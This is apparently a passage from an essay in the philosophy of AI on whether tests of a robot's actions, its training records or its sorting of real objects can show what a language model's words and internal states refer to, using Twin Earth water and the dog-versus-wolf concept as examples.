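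A test on a robot can also include the results of its actions. Suppose identical robots on Earth and Twin Earth receive the request "Fetch some water". They make the same movements, but one returns with H₂O and the other with XYZ, a difference that no test on text could reveal. However, if we switched off the Earth robot and moved it to Twin Earth overnight, it would fetch XYZ the next morning, although the reference of its word "water" would hardly have changed. Results are therefore an unreliable guide to inherited reference, which depends on where the word came from rather than on what is nearby. Still, a robot that reliably brings cats when people ask for cats has a causal connection to cats, which is a good reason to reject the interpretation on which "cat" refers to cherries.

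Action is even less decisive if content depends on selection. A robot whose language model never learned from its actions might fetch water just as well as one whose model did, so testers would need the training records to tell them apart. Action matters more when it is part of the training. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention newer models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that learn from images, language and records of movement together. In these systems, some states persist because they help the robot change the world as intended.

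They also take seriously the possibility that a model's states have content that matches no human concept, since its training differs so much from a human life. If no word or description reproduced a vector's effects, that would be some evidence that its content lies outside our vocabulary, although the testers might have missed the right description. Testers could also wrongly conclude that a vector matches a human concept. It could be interchangeable with "dog" in thousands of ordinary texts and yet track a category that includes some wolves and leaves out some dogs. Having a robot sort real animals might reveal the difference sooner than testing more text would.
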